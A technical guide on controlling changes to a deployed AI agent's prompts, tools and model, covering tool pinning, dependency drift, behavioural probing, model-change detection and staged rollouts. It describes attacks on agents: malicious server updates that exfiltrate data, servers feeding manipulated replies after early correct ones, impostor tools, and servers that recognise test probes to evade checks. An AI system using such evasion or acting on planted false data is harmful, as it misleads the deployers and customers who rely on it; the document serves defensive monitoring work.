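A deployer can measure how often reviewers catch harmful edits by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. Someone occasionally adds a harmful edit to the review queue, keeps it out of the live agent, and records whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers miss most of these edits, the approvals in the pinning record are weak evidence that the approved versions are safe.

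### Readable differences

Showing the reviewer the old and new wording together was enough for the refund description, but other important changes are harder to recognise.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a change in GitHub's MCP server. When an agent asks the server to create a repository without specifying whether it should be private, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The tool's definition also changed, so a pin would have flagged the release. But to see the effect, the reviewer would have had to know that the agent normally leaves that field out. The new default is safer, but an agent that publishes open-source projects would start putting them in private repositories.

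The display could include data from the agent's logs. If it showed that 94 of the agent's last 100 calls had left this field out, the reviewer would see at once that the new default mattered. Log data wouldn't reveal the problem with the train tickets, where the new sentence was accurate but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. A reviewer can find that sort of problem only by running the agent with the new text.

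Clear wording also doesn't help when people don't read it. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous commands were visible, and most testers still approved them.

### Sorting the changes

A deployer could try to reduce the review load by sorting edits by whether the supplier's version number changed. Edits made without a new version number would go to the top of the queue, and the rest would be treated as ordinary updates.

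It is sensible to review tools with new version numbers first, because an honest supplier usually raises the number when it changes something. But a new number doesn't show that a change is safe, since an attacker who controls a server can raise it as easily as the owner can. In Kraishan's census, all 370 servers that moved to a different host would have passed as ordinary updates, because each move came with a new version record. The number is also a poor guide to how important a change is, as the step from 1.3.0 to 1.4.0 in GitHub's server shows.

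A tool's behavior can change even when its version number stays the same. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed, although the researchers had kept the servers' versions fixed.

Ameur and colleagues propose requiring approval only if a tool's new input schema lets the agent send something that the old one didn't. In one real case, a tool for running commands gained an argument for choosing the shell, the program that interprets them. Every old call still worked, but a policy written for one shell no longer determined what a command would do. The rule would require review of that change, but not of one that only makes an optional field compulsory.

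| Rule | New approvals for existing tools |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| Only changes that let the agent send something new | 645 |

Most of the reduction of about two-thirds comes from ignoring changes in wording. Of the 2,004 changes, 807 affected only descriptions or titles. The retailer's new refund description is a change of this kind, so the rule would accept it without alerting anyone. The researchers acknowledge this limit, since their aim is to control what an approved tool can be asked to do.

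If a deployer also wanted to review new wording, the rule would cut the number of approvals by at most 28%, leaving at least 1,452. The rule is therefore more useful for ordering the review queue than for shortening it. For example, a deployer can review a new argument on a payment tool before a stricter schema on a search tool.

### Scheduled updates

The retailer could also keep its approved definitions and review all pending changes on one day each month. This avoids constant interruptions and removes some of the work. If a supplier rewords a description on Monday and restores the original on Friday, there is nothing to review. In Bharti's data, one comparison at the end of the 89 days would have covered at most 4,652 servers instead of 15,805 changes. Monthly reviews would reduce the work less, and the reduction for tool definitions may differ from that for registry entries.

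Waiting is particularly useful with new servers. Among the servers in Kraishan's census that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, which suggests that many publishers upload a server and fix it the same day. A deployer who waits a few weeks before approving a new server will avoid reviewing most of these early fixes.

The method works best for servers that run on the deployer's own machines. Anthropic points out that a deployer can keep a locally installed tool at one version, whereas the operator of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. Postponing the review of a remote tool's new definition therefore doesn't delay the change to the tool itself. A changed refund tool would stay blocked until the monthly review, so the retailer should review the change the same day. The deployer can't postpone updates to local servers indefinitely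 either, because old versions miss security fixes.

A monthly reviewer would also have to read all 71 changed definitions in one sitting. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty. People reviewing definitions may not show the same decline, but it would be prudent to split the queue over several days and start with the tools that can spend money or delete data.

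## What can change while every hash still matches?

A reviewer who reads every changed definition still sees only the text a supplier publishes about its tools. Suppose the retailer's supplier rewrites the function behind issue_refund, without changing its definition, so that every refund includes the delivery charge. The server still returns definition A, the retailer's program computes H(A), and the hash matches the pin. The agent pays out the wrong amounts, and its log still shows the approved manifest hash R1 for every run.

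The packages that the server's code uses, the data the server returns and the model that reads that data can also change while every hash still matches. A deployer can freeze the code and packages of a local server, but can only test a remote server or a hosted model from outside.

### The packages beneath a pinned server

An MCP server normally depends on dozens of other people's packages, and pinning the server's version doesn't pin theirs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes how James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found this problem in its lab. One server on an administrator's workstation was configured to use a single fixed release. Over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed the configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including the cryptography library and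 MCP's own development kit.

The coding assistants on that workstation started their servers with uvx, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. One project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a server needs, but uvx ignored it and used the looser list of declared dependencies. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it chose about 60 packages afresh from the Python Package Index, the public catalogue. An assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored copy, but the store held 19 builds of the same release and commit, or about one every two days.

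Frequent rebuilding is risky because a hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, and each rebuild is another chance to fetch it. In June 2026, a variant of the Shai-Hulud worm infected MCP-themed packages on the index and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. The servers on Corelight's workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, so malicious code in any of their packages would have run with the same access.

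An ordinary update can also break a server. According to a thread in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a server for Lean, a language for checking mathematical proofs, broke when uvx updated its dependencies, and users needed a workaround until the developer released a fix. The fix changed the required version of MCP's Python library from 1.12.3 or later to exactly 1.12.3. Pinning one library doesn't pin the packages it depends on, so a lock file has to list them all.

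Corelight also reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetches dependencies from a public registry. Some do so at every launch and others only at each installation or image build, so some will drift more slowly than the one on the workstation. Lagermann adds that every administrator he has talked to used at least one such server, though they were presumably not a random sample.

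To stop the drift, Corelight pinned each of five servers to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched the installed copy directly instead of through uvx, and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their lists of installed packages always matched those from the day of installation. This should happen when nothing reinstalls the packages, so the test is mainly evidence that no hidden updater was left.

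Frozen packages go out of date, however. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of them affected security. A deployer who freezes a server therefore becomes responsible for finding and installing security fixes. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and, if he finds one, releases an update the next morning. A scanner can do most of this checking, so it takes far less reading than reviewing new tool descriptions. The retailer can also add the lock file's hash to its release manifest.

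### Recording a tool's answers and asking again

The retailer can't freeze its supplier's remote server, but it can send the server the same requests from time to time and compare the replies. Chen and colleagues developed ProbeID, which does this in five steps.

1. At approval, the program generates valid test inputs, called probes, from the tool's input schema. They include the smallest and largest permitted values, each option in a list of choices, and requests with and without optional fields.
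2. It sends the probes to the trusted tool and stores the replies, after removing parts that always vary, such as timestamps and request numbers. The probes and replies form a bank.
3. Before the agent uses the tool, the program secretly draws a random sample from the bank and sends those probes again. If several tools could be the approved one, for example because an impostor has copied its description, it sends them to every candidate.
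4. It gives each new reply a distance from the stored one, between 0 for identical and 1 for completely different, and averages the distances for each candidate.
5. It accepts the candidate with the lowest average, provided that this average is below a set limit and clearly lower than the runner-up's. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or another rule has to decide.

For look_up_order, the retailer could place a few test orders whose status never changes and query them regularly. It couldn't test issue_refund this way, because every probe would pay a refund. Chen and colleagues confine probes to tools that only read data, or to a sandbox where actions have no real effect. A supplier might offer a sandbox for refunds, but the retailer would have to trust that the sandbox runs the same code as the live service.

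The sample has to be secret because a server that recognised the probes could return the stored answers to them and behave differently on everything else. In the researchers' tests, such a server passed every check that used a fixed set of probes, however large the set. With a random sample of m probes, the chance of catching a server that answers a fraction ρ of inputs correctly approaches 1 − ρ^m. If ρ is 0.9, 32 probes catch it about 97% of the time.

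### The number of probes

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how many probes are enough to identify the right tool among several candidates:

m > (2/γ²) × ln(2N/δ)

m is the number of probes sent to each candidate, and ln is the natural logarithm. N is the maximum number of candidates, including the real tool, and δ is the acceptable probability of choosing a wrong one. The margin γ is how much greater the closest wrong tool's expected distance from the stored replies is than the real tool's. If the real tool always repeats its replies exactly and the closest wrong tool gives a completely different reply to 30% of probes, γ is 0.3.

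A random sample of probes can make a tool look closer to or further from the stored replies than it is. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of values between 0 and 1, the probability that one candidate's average is off by γ/2 or more is at most 2e^(−mγ²/2). For N candidates, the probability that any of them is off by this much is at most N times as large. If none is off by this much, the real tool has the lowest average. Requiring 2Ne^(−mγ²/2) to be less than δ and solving for m gives the bound.

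With the real tool and eight impostors, N = 9. If γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, then 2/γ² is 22.2 and ln(2 × 9/0.05) is 5.89. Their product is 130.8, so 131 probes per candidate are enough, or 1,179 calls in total. Adding impostors raises the number per candidate only slowly, to 182 with 90 candidates. Reducing the margin γ to 0.1 raises it much more, to 1,178 with nine candidates.

The 131 probes are enough for a program that always picks the nearest candidate. ProbeID may abstain instead, so by the researchers' second theorem it needs four times as many probes, 524, to guarantee an answer with the same probability. The retailer usually has only one candidate, the server at the address it approved. With no runner-up, ProbeID checks only whether the distance is below the limit, and setting N to 1 in the formula gives 82 probes.

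Fewer probes may be enough in practice. Chen and colleagues tested random samples of probes on eight tools whose changes the bank could reveal. When any difference in a reply counted as a full mismatch, ProbeID wrongly accepted the changed tool in 15.4% of trials with 8 probes, 0.6% with 32 and none with 64. The graded distance needed 512 probes, because a single altered number in a long reply barely raises it. But counting every difference works only for tools that always give the same reply to the same probe, and 16 of the 59 real tools in the study gave varying replies.

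### What the probes found and missed

Over eleven weeks, seven of 59 tools changed their responses even though their versions were pinned. Three were weather tools with legitimately updated content. Another recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation, and its distance from the original replies rose from 0.10 to 1.00 within 55 days. The other three changed the format of their error messages after a reinstallation, because their development kit accepted two major versions of a validation library. Corelight had found the same kind of drift in lists of packages, and here it affected text that a model would read.

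Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of the seven cases. A changed reply is therefore a reason to investigate, much like a hash mismatch. A deployer who accepts the change has to record a new bank.

The researchers also tested whether probing protects an agent, using 16 tasks that involved four servers, each with a correct version and a harmful replacement. To find wrong data, they repeated each of the agent's calls on the correct server and compared the replies. Without checks, the replacements returned wrong data in 93 of 1,476 calls and tainted 15 of the 16 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 calls returned wrong data and 9 tasks were tainted. ProbeID refused 102 calls in that test, and it refused none when the servers were correct.

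Nine tainted tasks out of 16 is still a poor result, and all the remaining errors came from two tools. One works on arrays of numbers that the agent creates during a task, but the probes referred to an array that didn't exist. The other tool's schema allowed only seven distinct probes, and none of them revealed the change. More probes from the same bank wouldn't have helped. The benchmark's own score didn't reveal the errors either, because every task was scored a success with or without the wrong data.

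A harmful change may also go undetected because it affects too few inputs. In a separate test, the researchers altered the replies to one input in twenty, and ProbeID still accepted 14 of 22 tools after using its whole bank of probes. Some probes must have received altered replies, but the average distance stayed below the limit.

ProbeID also can't detect a server that copies the customer's data to a stranger and still returns the right answer. Something like this happened in 2025 with postmark-mcp, a server package that had been clean for fifteen versions. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reports that an update then silently began sending the messages the package processed to an unauthorised destination. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have kept the clean code. But the operator of a remote service can install such an update without telling customers,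 and comparing replies is unlikely to reveal it.

Detecting data theft requires watching what the server does besides answering requests. In *MCPShield* (2026), a language model periodically rates a server's drift from 1 to 5 using a fixed set of signals, including connections to new web domains, new files, new processes and reads of sensitive files. The model's instructions state that a change alone is not malicious. A deployer can collect most of these signals only if the server runs on the deployer's own machine. There, a firewall rule that permits only the expected destinations would be simpler and would stop the transfer.

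### Servers that start returning false data

A server may also pass every check at approval and return false data later. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested six models with servers that answered the first few calls correctly and then returned manipulated replies, without any change to the tool definitions. The 360 tasks covered finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. An attack counted as successful if the agent used the false data in its final answer without flagging it. Attacks succeeded in 69.5% of cases overall, with rates ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. The rate for Claude Opus 4.8, the newest of the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test, was 70.9%.

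The researchers attribute this to trust that the agent builds up during the correct calls. They can't confirm that explanation without results for servers that return false data from the first call, which they don't report. It seems at least as likely that an agent with only one source for a share price can't tell when the price is wrong. Attacks that needed the agent to do something improper mostly failed. For example, replies that tried to make the agent fetch secrets from outside the tool's scope succeeded in at most 11.4% of attempts on any model.

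The SHIELD defence sits between the agent and the server and learns from the early calls what normal replies look like. It looks for missing or empty fields, then for numbers and record counts far outside the earlier range. It can also use a language model to judge whether a reply is plausible given the task. If a flag is serious enough, SHIELD blocks the reply before the agent reads it.

SHIELD reduced the attacks' average success rate to 42.7%, but the reduction varied widely by task. For financial tasks the rate fell from 73.8% to 28.9%. For code repositories, whose long and varied replies make "normal" hard to define, it fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Attacks that returned genuine data about the wrong company or repository still worked 74.0% of the time, because nothing in the reply itself was false. When a server returned nothing at all, SHIELD could stop the agent from trying forever,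 but it couldn't supply the missing data.

SHIELD's false alarm rate is 7.7% per call, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe as low, but their sessions allowed up to 15 calls. If false alarms occurred independently, about 70% of 15-call sessions would contain at least one, which is too many for an agent that talks to customers.

ProbeID compares replies with answers recorded at approval, so it can detect that a request about one company now returns another's figures, as long as a probe covers that request and the right answer hasn't changed since. SHIELD has no recorded answers and learns what is normal from early calls. It sends no test requests, so it can monitor a refund tool without issuing refunds, and a server can't pass by detecting the probes. But if the false data begin in the early calls, SHIELD treats them as normal, and a server that alters its data slowly enough may stay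 within the range SHIELD accepts.

For a refund tool, a simple rule might work better than either. The retailer knows what each customer paid, so its program can refuse any larger refund before the call and compare the payment provider's record with the request afterwards. That comparison would have revealed the added delivery charges on the first day.

### A fixed model name

The release manifest identifies the model only by name. The retailer can't hash the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the provider keeps them on its own servers. But the retailer can choose the most specific name available. Rostamzadeh and colleagues, for example, ran GPT-5 as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, where the date identifies one release. The provider could later point a general name such as "gpt-5" at a newer release. Not every provider uses dates, and the same researchers list `grok-4.3` and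 `claude-opus-4-8` as exact versions.

A versioned model name is only as reliable as the provider's promise to keep serving the same model under it. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company recorded the switch in its public changelog. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have kept sending requests under the old name and version.

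A provider can also change how it serves a model without changing the weights. The programmer Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. But in August 2025, a faulty update to the software that runs the models degraded some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, while the model's name stayed the same.

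Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults from that summer. The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic later raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. The second fault occasionally made unlikely tokens probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the compiler that translates code for the hardware, sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

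Anthropic was already running benchmarks and releasing changes to small canary groups first. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a task can still succeed despite a faulty step. The company also relied on evaluations with too much random variation. It has since developed more sensitive ones and promised to run them continuously on the live service. A customer who had pinned the prompt, the tools and the model name would have seen every entry in the manifest match while the agent made odd mistakes.

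### Testing whether the model has changed

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a customer can't simply compare one answer with an old one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers instead. The customer sends the same prompts many times at approval and again later. For each prompt, the test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then computes

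distance = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

where S is the average similarity between answers from the two named collections. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance alone can produce, the test shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and recomputes it.

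With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The alterations included compressing the weights to cut costs (quantization) and adding a hidden statistical watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses that serve a model) for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence of what the same companies serve today.

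Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports using the test on shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It warns that a pass doesn't certify that an API faithfully serves the model it claims to provide, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Two methods from 2026 are meant for regular monitoring. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) presents Stability Monitor, which collects short answers to a fixed set of prompts every few hours, converts them into vectors and compares their distribution with a baseline. It adds up evidence across checks, so it can eventually detect a change too small for a single check to reveal. When it reports a change, it uses the latest answers as the new baseline.

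B3IT, a method from Chauvin and colleagues, needs far fewer requests because it chooses its prompts carefully. It runs the model at its lowest temperature, the setting at which the model should always choose the most probable token. For some inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so only one appears. B3IT finds such inputs by trial and error, then keeps sending them to check whether both tokens still appear. It found at least one such input for 78% of the 131 endpoints the researchers searched.

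| Method | Requests per check | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | About 250, up to 50 tokens each | Detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials |
| Stability Monitor | 800, a few tokens each | Detected four kinds of change at the next check; a small change in temperature took 18 checks |
| B3IT | 15, one token each | Found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days |

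Hourly monitoring with B3IT would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year at the prices in that trial. Most of the endpoints were cheap, so the share that changed may differ for the leading companies' best models. Chauvin and colleagues could tie only one of the eight changes directly to a public announcement, the Mistral switch at Together AI.

A detected change can have a harmless cause. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint run by the company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Some endpoints also vary so often that a customer would soon ignore the alarms. In November 2025, nearly every check of Kimi K2 at the provider DeepInfra found a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's creator, found none.

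Monitoring with few requests is also likely to miss a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, as they initially did in Anthropic's case, 15 independent requests have only an 11% chance of including at least one of them. At 16%, the chance is 93%. But follow-up requests to Anthropic tended to stay on one server, so a monitor might reach only healthy servers while some customers reached only faulty ones. Sending the monitor's requests in separate conversations and from more than one account would make that less likely.

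None of these methods measures whether the agent does its job worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and the difference in accuracy on a coding benchmark. After an alarm, the retailer still has to run its own refund tasks to find out. It should also log the date of each detected change, because runs from before and after the change carry the same manifest hash and it couldn't otherwise separate them.

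## How is a change to a prompt or tool rolled out in stages?

The supplier's new description of issue_refund is waiting for approval, and the retailer has to find out how the agent will behave with it. The retailer first runs the agent with the new text where mistakes do no harm, then tries it on a small share of its customers.

Suppose that in the same week the support manager wants to add the sentence "keep replies under 60 words" to the system prompt, and the team puts both changes into one release. The release would go through these stages.

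| Stage | What the retailer compares | What stops the release | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New manifest | Old and new manifests, entry by entry | A difference that nobody proposed | What the agent does with the text |
| Differential test | Tool calls, outcomes and replies on fixed tasks | Fewer look-ups before refunds; any refund that a task forbids | Requests that nobody thought to include |
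| Line removal | The candidate with and without each change | A harmful line that the team can't drop or repair | Harm outside the test tasks |
| Replay | Both versions on recorded customer requests | New refund calls that a reviewer finds wrong | How customers respond to the new replies |
| Canary | Both versions on live conversations at the same time | One refund on a stranger's order; a set drop in look-ups | Rare or slow effects |
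| Soak period | The same measures, plus disputes and corrections | A late rise in either | Anything slower than the soak |
| Widening | The same measures at each larger share | The same limits as in the canary | Problems that appear only at a still larger share |

The team should write down the stopping rules before it sees any results, because after two weeks of work on a release, people easily find reasons to excuse a bad number.

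### Freezing the candidate

The live agent's manifest has hash R1. R2 was the manifest with only the new refund description, so the one with both changes is R3. When the program compares R3 with R1, it should find exactly two differences, in the system prompt and in issue_refund. A third difference, such as a newer model version, means that somebody else's change was included by mistake, and the team should remove it before testing anything.

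From then on, nobody may edit the candidate. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents that propose changes to themselves. If a candidate changes during the canary, the version in use is no longer the one that passed the tests, so each correction normally counts as a new candidate. This is inconvenient when the correction is a single word, but even a small edit can have a large effect.

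Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives similar advice in its Agentic AI Lens, a collection of guidance for companies that build agents. *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends versioning tool permissions and decision limits as well as prompts. It also warns against treating a prompt edit as low-risk just because no code has changed. The guidance contains no measurements of how well these steps work, and AWS sells the services it recommends for them.

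### The same tasks under both versions

For the differential test, the team writes perhaps 40 tasks. In some, the order exists and the parcel is lost. In others, the customer gives an order number that doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else, or asks only about the returns policy. Each run starts with a fresh copy of a test order database.

Developers can compare two versions of ordinary software directly because the same input usually gives the same output, but an agent can phrase its reply differently each time and still be right. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, add that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's steps. For example, two versions may both tell a customer that the refund is on its way, although only one looked up the order first. If the other happened to use the right order number,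 the database also ends up the same, and only the tool calls differ.

Checking the tool calls isn't enough either, because an agent can look up an order, learn that it belongs to another customer, and refund it anyway. So the team also checks which orders the test database lists as refunded after each test. Huo and colleagues find that developers can often see trajectories in monitoring software but rarely turn them into automatic tests.

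Results vary between runs, so the retailer runs each task several times under each version. It should also compare R1 with itself, since any difference there is due to chance. Alternating the versions also helps, because a change at the model's provider will then affect both about equally.

*AutoSaddler* (2026) is a system that improves an agent's program automatically. When an individual test that used to pass fails after an edit, the system compares the two trajectories, finds the step where they diverge, and checks whether the edit could have affected that step. If it couldn't have, the failure was probably due to chance. This works less well for a system prompt, because the model reads it at every step and an edit could have affected any of them. In that case, only repeated runs can show whether the edit caused the failure.

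An average over all tasks can hide the damage. If 10 of the 40 tasks involve refunds and success on those falls by 20 percentage points, the overall score falls by only 5. In experiments reported in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), well-meant additions to prompts improved some abilities and worsened others. The abilities affected included following a strict output format and citing sources. *CASPER* (2026) therefore divides the tests into slices that perform consistently and uses the agent's logs to decide which slices a change has most likely harmed. The retailer can divide the tests by hand and report refund tasks separately.

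*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail, so that a test with too few runs to decide isn't reported as a pass. The new version has regressed if its success rate is lower than the old one's by more than a margin chosen in advance. *AgentAssay* also reduces each run to a fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as its tool use and the structure of its steps, and tests whether two sets of fingerprints differ.

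The evidence for the fingerprints is weak. Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models and reports that fingerprints had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail testing had none. But the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout the comparison, so there was no drop for pass-or-fail testing to detect. Trials with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation, and without them, some of the changes the fingerprints detected could be false alarms. The paper also gives the 86% figure as 79% in places.

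Bhardwaj's reductions in test runs need similar caution. A test that stops once it has enough evidence needed 22 runs instead of 100, but that result came from agents that never failed. Another of his methods needs no new runs because it analyses recorded ones, but R3 can't use it yet because it has no recorded runs.

### Removing the changed lines one at a time

Suppose the share of refunds that follow an order look-up drops from 98% under R1 to 78% under R3. The drop stops the release, but the team doesn't know which change caused it. The team can find out by removing the changes from R3 one at a time and rerunning the tasks. Two changes allow only four possible versions, so this table shows invented results for all of them.

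| Manifest | Refund description | Short-reply sentence | Refunds that follow a look-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Old | No | 98% |
| R2 | New | No | 90% |
| R4 | Old | Yes | 97% |
| R3 | New | Yes | 78% |

Removing only the sentence from R3 restores 12 points, and removing only the new description restores 19. These add up to 31 points, more than the 20 that were lost, because each change makes the other more harmful.

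The team could instead start from R1 and add one change at a time. The short-reply sentence then lowers the score by only 1 point and looks harmless. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) revised a prompt in three ways at once, then used this design to test two of the changes separately. It left out the third because that change could have no effect in its program. Adding changes one at a time shows what each does alone, but it misses harm that only a combination causes. In April 2026, Anthropic attributed the harm from its length limits to such a combination, and it had identified the limits by removing lines.

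Testing every combination of changed lines quickly becomes impractical, since ten lines give 2^10 = 1,024 versions. A reasonable compromise is to remove one line at a time, which gives ten versions, and test pairs only where the separate effects don't add up to the total. With many lines and few runs, one line will probably seem harmful by chance, so the team should confirm the result with fresh runs before dropping that line.

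The retailer drops the short-reply sentence. The simplest solution would be to also reject the supplier's new description and keep the old one. Suppose instead that the retailer accepts the description and adds its own sentence to the system prompt, "look up the order before any refund". This new candidate, R5, goes through the differential test from the beginning. Its look-up rate is 98%, so it moves to the next stage.

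### Replaying real requests without paying anyone

The fixed tasks contain only problems that the team thought of when writing them. Real customers misspell order numbers and ask about two parcels in one message. The retailer can therefore test R5 on last week's recorded conversations, but the agent must not issue real refunds during the replay.

During replay, a stub replaces issue_refund. It presents the new description to the model, logs the arguments of each call, and returns a realistic confirmation without paying anyone. If it returned an error, the agent would apologise or try again, and the comparison would be worthless. For look_up_order, the program returns the recorded answer, because the order's status may have changed since. The replay should also run without credentials for the payment service, so that a setup mistake can't cost money.

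*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a mock replay, in which the agent gets the recorded tool results and reasons again with a new prompt or model. The resulting report shows whether the agent drew the same conclusion at each step. Replaying a batch of 50 past cases gives the share that end in the same verdict.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets developers choose which steps of a recorded run to execute live and which to take from the recording. In one of its six test cases, an agent issued a refund as large as the order's identification number, and the repaired tool caps refunds. When the tool ran live with the recorded arguments, the test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code, as it did in the other five cases. A test that took every step from the recording rejected both versions because it never ran the tool's new code.

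Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Their test detected 51. Another 110 had no effect that a test built from those recordings could have detected, and the other 31 altered details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. Chawla and Koul wrote the six cases themselves and used simulated models, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would find.

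The retailer changed text that the model reads, so it needs the opposite arrangement, with the model running live and the tool results coming from the recording. If R5 skips a look-up that R1 made, Chronicle stops with an error because the number of calls no longer matches, and the retailer learns that the agent's behaviour has changed. But Chronicle finds a recorded result by the tool's name and the position of the call, so if R5 looks up a different order, it could receive data for the order that R1 looked up. The replay program should compare the arguments too.

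Replay becomes less reliable the more R5 diverges from R1. If R5 calls a tool that R1 never called, the recording has no result to return. The customer's later messages are also replies to R1, so if R5 asks a different question, the next recorded message won't answer it. The retailer can reduce this problem by comparing one turn at a time, giving R5 the original conversation up to that point. The recordings also contain customers' personal data, which the program should remove before storing them.

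In a related method, shadow traffic, the program copies incoming requests to the new version but doesn't send the new version's replies to anyone. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places this step between offline checks and the canary, for changes to a model or to the software and hardware that run it. Shadow traffic for an agent needs the same stubs as replay.

### Keeping each customer on one version

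In the canary, R5 serves real customers and pays real refunds. The retailer has to decide which 5% of customers receive it. *Prompt CI/CD*, a guide from the prompt-management software company Langfuse, splits traffic 90 to 10 by drawing a random number for each request. That is adequate for single questions, but in a longer conversation the customer could switch versions between messages. R1 might ask for an order number and R5 might then handle the reply, so the outcome couldn't be attributed to either version alone.

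The retailer can instead compute a number from the customer's identifier.

```text
bucket = H(release name + customer ID) mod 100
use R5 if bucket < 5, otherwise R1
```

The same customer always lands in the same bucket, even when they return the next day to ask about a late refund. Raising the limit from 5 to 25 adds customers without moving any back. Including the release name means a different 5% goes first next time. The program should also store the manifest hash with each conversation, so that a conversation that began under R1 finishes under R1 even if the retailer raises the limit partway through. Stopping the canary is an exception, because conversations that began under R5 can't safely continue under it.

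Damage from a bad change can be limited by restricting the new version's permissions and workload, as well as its share of traffic. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* allows all three, and suggests that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that pays money needs more limits. The retailer could send any refund above 50 euros to an employee during the canary. It should apply the same cap to a comparison group on R1, or the two versions won't be doing the same job.

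The retailer compares look-ups before refunds, money refunded per conversation, and transfers to an employee in the two groups over the same hours. Some events, such as a refund on another customer's order, should stop the canary at once. For rates, AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* advises starting with limits based on the current agent's performance and tightening them later. The limits have to catch bad releases without blocking good ones. Somebody also needs clear authority to stop the canary without calling a meeting.

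AWS also suggests matching release times with changes in quality, but *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) shows how that can fail. Reviewers rated a live agent before and after three releases, and the largest jump in their ratings came seven weeks after the last one. The change log wasn't enough to tell whether that release had taken weeks to show its full effect, a change had reached the live agent without being logged, or the mix of interviews had changed.

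A canary with several changes has the same weakness as R3. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a new search-ranking system that entered its platform's usual live test together with many other changes. Its developers make no claim about its live effect because they can't separate it from the effects of the other changes. The retailer should therefore put one change at a time into the canary, or at least find out offline first which change causes which effect.

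### Soaking and widening

The retailer should make the soak period long enough to reveal the slowest effect it cares about. A customer may take days to complain about a wrong refund, and the finance team may only notice at the end of the month. If R5 refunds too easily, some people will learn to exploit it, and the abuse will grow over several weeks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends watching 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which would usually reveal a crash or a burst of angry messages but would miss these refund problems.

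The soak should also have an end date, because a forgotten canary leaves two versions in service, and each later change then needs testing against both. If the measures stay within their limits, the retailer might widen the rollout from 5% to 25%, 50% and 100%, checking them again at each stage. It should keep R1 ready even after reaching 100%, because some problems appear only at full volume. For example, the new version may send employees more cases than they can handle.

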